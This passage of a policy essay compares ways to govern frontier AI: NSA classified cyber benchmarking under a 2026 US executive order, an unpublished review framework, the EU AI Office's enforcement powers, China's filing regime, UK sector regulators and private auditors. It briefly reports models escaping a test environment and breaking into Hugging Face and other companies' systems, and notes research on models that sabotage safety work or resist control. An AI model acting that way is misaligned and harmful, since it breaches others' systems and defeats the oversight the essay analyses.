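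One argument AISI's founders made against relying on companies' own tests was that testing requires secret knowledge. This can count against civilian testers too. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs an electricity grid, a civilian tester can confirm that the attack works in a simulation. An intelligence analyst may know that a hostile state has been using the same flaw for a year, in which case the model has added little. Or the analyst may know that nobody has found it before and that hundreds of substations depend on the software. The test score is the same in both cases. With weapons, the secret knowledge is how real programmes succeeded and where they got stuck.

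Publishing the details of a test can also do harm. If a detailed report shows that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, a hostile government learns which model to steal and what to use it for. If the testers publish their tasks, developers can train a model on them, and a good score then means little. If they publish the pass mark, a developer can aim just below it.

The security agencies also have much of what classified testing requires: cleared specialists, secure facilities, and classified links to allies. They already defend networks, so they can act on what they find. A civilian institute that discovered a threat to military communications would have to report it to the NSA anyway.

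However, a tester who is skilled in hacking and understands malware but has never built a scaffold for a model can easily underestimate what the model can do. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June 2026 that its successor had done "no hiring of experts" for judging models, PYMNTS reported. He was talking about the administration as a whole, and the NSA does not publish details of its staff. Secure buildings also don't guarantee that information about models will stay safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

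### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It begins with a promise not to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2, on defence, gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, must help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

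Section 3 contains the testing scheme. Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several others, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The wording is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. The think tank IAPS read it to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interpreted it as making the director responsible for both.

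Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, who receive it before the public does. Accounts of the order, including Breaking Defense (2026), often count the 30 days from publication instead. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer five and still be within the framework.

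Under clause (c), none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI. Section 5 makes the work depend on money Congress has provided. It also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot rely on the order to sue.

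A developer can therefore refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but it has no say in whether the NSA runs its benchmark. Breaking Defense described the benchmarking as NSA oversight with no opting out. In practice, the NSA still needs a copy of a model, or access to it, to test it.

Events in June made the voluntary part look less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). It used export controls, because officials feared that foreign adversaries would use Fable, the public version of Mythos, to attack American companies and infrastructure (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. In the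 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic who had predicted an involuntary licensing regime felt vindicated.

Clause (c) is still accurate, since the administration acted against Anthropic under other powers. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will remember what happened to earlier models. This is an awkward success for supporters of classified testing. The government showed that it could stop a release, but Khan called its method for deciding which releases to stop "opaque, almost vibes-based".

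### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework at the start of August, roughly on time, and showed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. The companies could not scan or photograph it. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), they were essentially relying on memory. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

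Most of what outsiders know comes from meeting attendees who spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described a covered model as closed, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework didn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits employees' access. If the limits apply to its own engineers, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) suggested they might, the review could disrupt work at a developer whose staff already use the new model.

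The same sources said that officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which makes the NSA's director responsible for designating models. The NSA may decide which models are covered while a wider group decides what to do about them, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Axios also reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems.

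The framework leaves out open models, though it could not have done much about Chinese ones anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, another Chinese model. The civilian institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and they did not need Moonshot to join an American scheme to do so. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. Exclusion also puts American developers of open models at a disadvantage, because customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval.

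The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the framework than for the tests. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defended keeping the framework private, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But publishing a rule about access logs would help a small developer see what it had to prepare for and reveal little to a hostile state. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from both left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that the companies that had read it were the big ones.

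Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed pairing classified benchmarks with a public screening threshold based on computing power or capability. Export controls already use published measures such as processor speed. A public threshold would flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but developers would know when to expect testing, and the NSA would not have to reveal its tests.

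A Semafor columnist observed that nobody tests medicines or cars by secret methods, and offered a less flattering explanation for the secrecy. The columnist thought that the White House had little to hide yet because the methods barely existed. If that is right, publishing them would reveal how immature the tests are, which allies and developers would also want to know.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

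A real case in December 2026 suited the argument for secrecy unusually well. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

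The public had first heard of the matter three days earlier, when an NSA advisory told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The advisory cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

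On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called it "new" and "valid", and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not say which ones, and said questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC urged organisations to follow its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030.

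Much of this went as supporters of classified testing would hope. The companies could take a dangerous discovery to people able to assess the mathematics and keep it secret. A close ally learned of it through an existing channel, and defenders received a warning that did not give attackers a method. The secrecy also hindered defenders less than it might have, because whichever algorithm was weak, the remedy was to adopt the post-quantum standards, which were already public. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own adoption of the standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

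Outsiders, however, could check almost nothing. They did not know which algorithms were weak, what an attack would cost or how long the government had known. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people not to underestimate the problem. His advice concerned "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", two very common kinds of encryption. The NSA wanted its networks to move faster, while the NCSC did not change its dates. The agencies may have disagreed or may have been addressing different audiences, but a hospital's head of IT could not tell which.

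*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a threat whose seriousness even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official assured the public that "people don't need to hoard food". On 5 December, the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to avoid more confusion. Better coordination can prevent mixed messages, but it leaves the public with fewer independent sources of information.

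On 30 November, in the same week, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which its unreleased models had found. Independent cryptographers could read the work and said that the attack was not practical, although it had sounded worse than the secret discovery because everyone was supposed to adopt these standards. They could not check the secret discovery in the same way. Publishing a usable attack on encryption that banks and hospitals rely on would have been reckless, but keeping the evidence secret left the public without an independent assessment of it.

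The episode is also limited evidence for testing by the NSA, because the companies found the weaknesses in their own tests and voluntarily disclosed them. Nothing public suggests that the NSA's benchmark or the pre-release review played any part. The episode does support having a security agency that can receive a dangerous finding and act on it, but a country could have such an agency under almost any testing arrangement.

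### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' main criticism of the order is that if the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outsider can catch a mistake. Suppose the threshold is too high because the testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. The model falls below it, the government does not ask for early access, and the process appears to have worked. A published test at least gives other researchers a chance to notice such an error.

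The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that classified criteria would not go through public comment, as an ordinary rule would have to, and that developers might not know in advance whether their models were covered. The firm also expected foreign developers to hesitate before submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency. A French company, for example, might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would use what it learned for purposes other than testing.

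The NSA has an interest in using these models as well as judging them. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a memorandum to speed up their own use of AI and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants a model for its own work may be reluctant to recommend delay, or may be more inclined to recommend that only the government should have it. There is no public evidence that either has happened. By November, CAISI, the obvious civilian counterweight, was reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

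Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage. A bank or software company with early access to a powerful model can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the model, while its competitors wait. Early access is a sensible way to protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for who gets it. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify. If they cannot, AISI could lose the kind of access it had to Mythos Preview, which it received while the model was still closed to the public.

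The Federation of American Scientists proposed a remedy for each problem in October 2026. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions those partners perform.

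This would keep the tests secret while letting a second group of specialists look for errors. The Federation considered the extra time and expense manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. It is probably right about the contracts, but the review window is at most 30 days. An assessor who needed one week would use almost a quarter of that, and one who disagreed with the NSA would need longer. The centres could save time by checking the benchmark and the threshold in advance, then reviewing only the difficult cases when a model arrived.

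The assessors' independence is a harder problem, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint and pay them. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal also from the Federation of American Scientists, would have created a centre of this kind for the Commerce Department. Assessors who answered to Commerce would have more freedom to tell the NSA that it was wrong, but a new laboratory would take longer to set up than a contract with an existing one.

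None of these changes would widen what the government tests for. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which may be broader, but nobody can rely on the phrase without a definition. The order's omission of biological and chemical weapons is odd, because secret knowledge of them is among the best reasons to involve security agencies. The order also has no test for whether a model sabotages safety research or resists human control. AISI studies these behaviors, which would matter even if the model never broke into a network.

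## The case for regulators with legal powers

Neither AISI nor the NSA can order a company to hold back a model, and supporters of regulation see this as the main defect of both. A regulator with the right legal powers can give that order.

Developers' consent is a weak basis even for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. In *MPs on AI*, Rowe relayed a 2024 finding by the Commons science committee that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. A voluntary scheme also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that hands over its model and waits for the results loses time to a rival that refuses. A legal duty applies to both. Legal powers also matter in negotiations that never reach court, because a company is less likely to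 ignore a request for a document if the regulator can follow it with a fine.

Supporters disagree about who should hold these powers. The EU and China each gave them to a central supervisor, while Britain has relied on its existing industry regulators.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of these companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold,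 so the notice can be due before training ends.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not delay the powers over models, which began on 2 August 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

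The mildest power, in Article 91, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. If this is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can ask for the source code or for access through an API, which lets the testers' software query the model.

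The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act.

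Article 93 goes furthest. It allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

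The Act uses the word "request" throughout, but developers that refuse risk a fine under Article 101. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

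The Commission can evaluate a frontier model before release, according to Stan, but only if the AI Office knows about the model and asks in time. A recall is also of little use once the developer has published the model's weights.

### The first four months

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission took up these powers with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, recalled in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mätzler took the requests to mean that the Commission assumed companies had used the previous year to prepare. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their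 heavier duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build products on other companies' models.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog. The duty to report serious incidents had by then applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaching it.

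In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had entered other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed American reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month.

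It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, and the models broke out while the companies were testing the models' hacking abilities. The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the companies had meant to test in a closed environment. A court may have to decide whether a simulation accidentally connected to the internet counts as real-world conditions.

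The Commission is also preparing for slow cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft procedural rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. A small team needs time to build a case that will survive in court. But ten years is longer than chatbots like ChatGPT have existed, and a fine that late would punish a company for a model no longer in use.

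The record so far supports the power to require answers much better than the power to stop a model. Within three weeks of gaining its authority, the Commission obliged companies to answer its questions, which AISI has never been able to do. But the Commission has not announced a fine or the withdrawal of a model. The national authorities that are supposed to supervise AI products have also fallen behind. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission.

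### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required developers to go through a regulator before public release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to services for the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the filing works like a licence. The regulator's provincial office tests the model, the national office reviews the result, and the company waits for acceptance before it opens the service. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services.

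A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out the tests that companies must run. It lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test the model on 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Because a model that refuses everything would pass that test, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate sample of permissible questions.

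This is good evidence that a state can make testing a condition of release for hundreds of services and still have a competitive industry. Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, both developed their models under these rules. The rules are much weaker evidence that a regulator can judge dangerous capabilities. The tests mostly measure whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable to the state, and none of the 31 risks is a model's ability to break into a network or help someone build a weapon. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which would be far too many if those answers explained how to grow a pathogen. The rules also don't cover models that a company trains and uses only internally.

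### Britain's sector regulators

Sunak's government chose a different course in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duty.

The main reason was that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. The same language model might summarise a patient's notes, answer a bank's customers and talk to a child through a toy. The medicines regulator knows the harm a missed diagnosis can cause and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) knows how firms mislead customers, while a new AI regulator would have to learn both. Existing regulators also already have inspectors and legal powers. Equality law, for example, applies to a recruitment tool that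 discriminates against women whether or not the tool contains AI.

Labour ministers kept this approach. In a written answer on 28 April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ..." (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the government had promised to help regulators improve their capabilities, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence on risks.

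Some people who want more law also support the approach. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator but favoured a short act requiring existing regulators to apply the principles. He wanted it passed quickly and warned against repeating the years of argument over the Online Safety Act. Lord Young, another Conservative, also opposed a cross-sector regulator and thought more rules would favour large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts".

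Financial regulators are among the best-resourced in the country, so they are a fair test of whether existing bodies are ready. The Commons Treasury Committee found that neither the FCA nor the Bank of England ran AI stress tests, which show how firms would cope if automated systems caused a market shock or a cyberattack. Since 2024 the Treasury has been able to put critical suppliers to the financial system under the regulators' supervision, but it had not designated any major AI or cloud provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach, as BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported, and asked the FCA for detailed guidance by the end of 2026. Regulators with less money are unlikely to be further ahead.

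In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain.

The largest gap is in the AI supply chain, and better-prepared sector regulators would not close it. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can find unknown flaws in the software of a power grid. The energy regulator can tell network companies to strengthen their defences, and the FCA can tell banks to be careful with the model. Neither can tell the developer to test the model before release or to delay it, because the developer is neither an energy company nor a bank.

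The Information Commissioner's Office covers part of the gap. William Malcolm, who works there, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its remit extends to anywhere in the supply chain that personal data are processed, from training a model to the apps built on it. It can therefore investigate a developer that trains a model on medical records without a legal basis. Its remit doesn't cover every risk, because a model trained on lawful data can still be good at hacking.

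In the June debate, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, argued that regulation at the point of use could not deal with a model like Claude Mythos, whose risks arose during development. Anthropic had chosen to withhold the model from the public, but a company more interested in profit might have released it. Lord Young, by contrast, argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate the model showed that developers had a commercial incentive to put safety first. That may be true of Anthropic, but it doesn't address Watson's concern about other companies.

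The phrase "vast majority" does leave room for exceptions, and in 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. By October 2026 there was still no bill, and Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

### Should powers wait for expertise?

Giving an agency powers it cannot use well has its own dangers. In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004), the political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty built a mathematical model of a politician who writes a law and a bureaucrat who carries it out. The bureaucrat knows more about the policy and may want a different result. The politician sets limits in the law and can punish the bureaucrat for results outside them. Unlike most earlier models of this kind, theirs lets the bureaucrat aim at a result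 and miss. They use "capacity" narrowly, to mean how closely the results match the aim.

They found that low capacity weakens a bureaucrat's reason to obey the law. Suppose a law gives an agency 30 days to review an AI model, and the agency would prefer 40. An efficient agency always finishes on the day it plans, so it is certain to be punished if it plans for 40 days and certain to escape punishment if it plans for 30. A disorganised agency finishes up to 20 days early or late, with every outcome in that range equally likely. It breaks the limit 75% of the time if it plans for 40 days and 50% of the time if it plans for 30. Planning to obey therefore cuts its risk of punishment by only 25 percentage points, compared with 100 for the efficient agency.

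Legislators therefore have less control over a weak agency, partly because its results are erratic and partly because it has less reason to try to comply. They could increase the punishment, but half the time it would fall on an agency that had done its best. Huber and McCarty also found that politicians with a weak bureaucracy have little incentive to improve it, or to improve institutions such as the courts, so the weakness tends to last.

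They were writing about countries whose civil services struggle to carry out ordinary laws, and the bureaucrats in their model understand the policy, which an AI regulator might not. Their reasoning still applies, and it extends to the companies. If evaluators cannot reliably distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one may be fined while the other escapes, so neither gains much by spending more on safety.

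This supports Sunak's decision to build expertise before writing laws. But the trap is a reason not to wait, because a legislature has little reason to pay for skills its agency has no authority to use. Britain is a partial exception, because AISI attracted money and specialists without any legal powers. Three years after AISI opened, however, its expertise had not led to powers. Delay also burdens businesses. In January 2026 one peer complained that companies had to prepare for heavy-handed measures while ministers left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

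Legal powers can also build a regulator's expertise by giving it information that outsiders cannot get. A regulator that receives risk assessments from every leading developer can see when one company skipped a test that the others thought necessary. The EU left a year between the start of companies' duties and the start of enforcement, which gave companies time to prepare their documents and the AI Office time to recruit people who could understand them. The office's evaluation unit is small, so the companies may have prepared better than the office did.

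How much expertise a regulator needs depends on the power it is using. An official needs almost no knowledge of AI to see that a company reported an incident two months late. Deciding whether a risk assessment is adequate takes specialists. Ordering the withdrawal of a model that millions of people use takes both specialists and strong evidence, because wrongly withdrawing it or wrongly leaving it in use could do serious harm. Parliament could therefore immediately create duties to hand over documents and report incidents, but require an independent evaluation before anyone uses a power to stop a release. This would also limit the problem Huber and McCarty described, since an agency with simple, checkable tasks has fewer chances to miss its aim.

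### The Commons committee's recommendations

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed British proposal in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

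The committee identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. The EU has already legislated on several of them, so its AI Act gives some idea of what closing them would involve.

| Gap the committee found in the UK | Position under EU law |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly covered: the Act defines systemic risk, but developers largely set their own limits |
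| No statutory power to get access to models | Covered by Article 92 |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly covered: the Commission can appoint independent experts |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Disputed, because the Act excludes most testing before a model is on the market |
| No required safety evidence before release | Partly covered: developers must assess risks but do not need approval |
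| No mandatory incident reporting | Covered for systemic-risk models |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | Covered by Article 93 |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | Largely open: a recall cannot retrieve copies |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Mostly a matter for other laws |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Covered by the EU's general whistleblower law |

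The committee did not think regulation alone would be enough, and also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles British workplace safety law, which makes employers responsible for finding and controlling the risks they create. Applied to AI, it would leave most of that work to developers, who have the expertise. The regulator would still need enough specialists to judge whether a developer had done all it reasonably could.

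The committee wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risks are acceptable. It also did not want AISI to lose the companies' cooperation. That could happen if AISI became the enforcer, because engineers may speak less freely to an inspector who can fine their employer. In the June debate, Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, described a bill that would keep the roles separate. It would make AISI an independent statutory body that tests models and advises the government and Parliament, and leave others to act on the advice. He also wanted to protect AISI from a future government that might repurpose it or shut it down overnight.

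Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister's principles of 30 November incorporated many of the report's.

Any British law would also be hard to enforce against most of the leading developers, which have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could still bind them as the EU does, by making compliance a condition of offering a model in the country, but Britain is a smaller market, so a developer could more easily do without it. A British regulator could do even less about model weights already published abroad. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

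## The case for outside verifiers and self-regulation

Expert institutes, security agencies and regulators all need officials who understand frontier models nearly as well as the developers do. Some people think no government can maintain that expertise. Developers' staff work with a model for months before outsiders see it, and they have the computing power to study it closely. By the time officials have agreed on a test and funded it, the model it was meant for may be out of date. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

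Supporters of outside verification and self-regulation would leave the technical work to developers or to third-party verifiers, which are organisations other than the developer or the government that check the developer's claims. A private verifier can pay market salaries, hire within weeks and serve clients in many countries, so governments don't each have to build the same laboratory. Outside verification has many precedents. Private accountants audit large companies' books, and interface, a European think tank, points out that EU law requires outside assessment of products as ordinary as syringes and boilers.

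### Licensed private regulators

The most ambitious design came from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under their proposal, governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms, and would regulate those firms instead of the AI companies.

The government decides what outcome it wants, then licenses any private regulator, whether a business or a charity, that can show its methods achieve that outcome. Every developer must sign up with a licensed regulator, which writes its own rules and runs its own tests. If a regulator falls short of the outcome, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

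Suppose the government requires that no more than one in 100,000 attempts to get weapons instructions from a model succeed. One private regulator might inspect the training data, while another monitors conversations. Developers would move to whichever regulator met the target most cheaply, so civil servants would not have to work out which method is better. Regulators could not attract clients by being lenient, since all would have to meet the same target.

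This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, uses the example of consumers' access to bank credit, which statisticians can count, but nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. If a private regulator's clients go three years without a disaster, the regulator may be excellent or lucky, and the government would need its own tests to tell which. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need the technical expertise to evaluate private regulators' results, and that the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic. If the market had only two or three private regulators, a government might hesitate to close one.

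*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to examine how a government should reward private regulators. In its model, the government should pay regulators all the time, except when it finds that they missed something they should have caught. Paying a bounty for each unsafe practice they catch works less well, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking. Bounties then become scarce, and regulators lose their reason to invest in better tests. The recommended scheme requires someone in government who can find what the regulators missed.

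The same paper asks whether start-ups in this market could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. The worry is serious at the frontier, where there are so few developers that losing one client could put a small verifier out of business.

California's legislature considered a version of the idea in 2025. Senate Bill 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in court if their models injured people. The bill stalled in committee that year.

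### Auditors and published standards

In a more modest design, private firms audit developers but don't make the rules. They check whether a developer meets standards that somebody else has published and whether its safety claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, and that publishing more information cannot fix this because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Auditors would therefore need secure access to them.

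They set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check a company continuously, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them. A reader who knows an audit's level knows how much it could have missed. Several authors work for organisations that already test models for developers, so they know the practical problems and would also gain from more auditing.

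Existing laws mostly do not strictly require outside assessment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use independent evaluators in some circumstances. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* says the New York law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion, and calls for making it mandatory.

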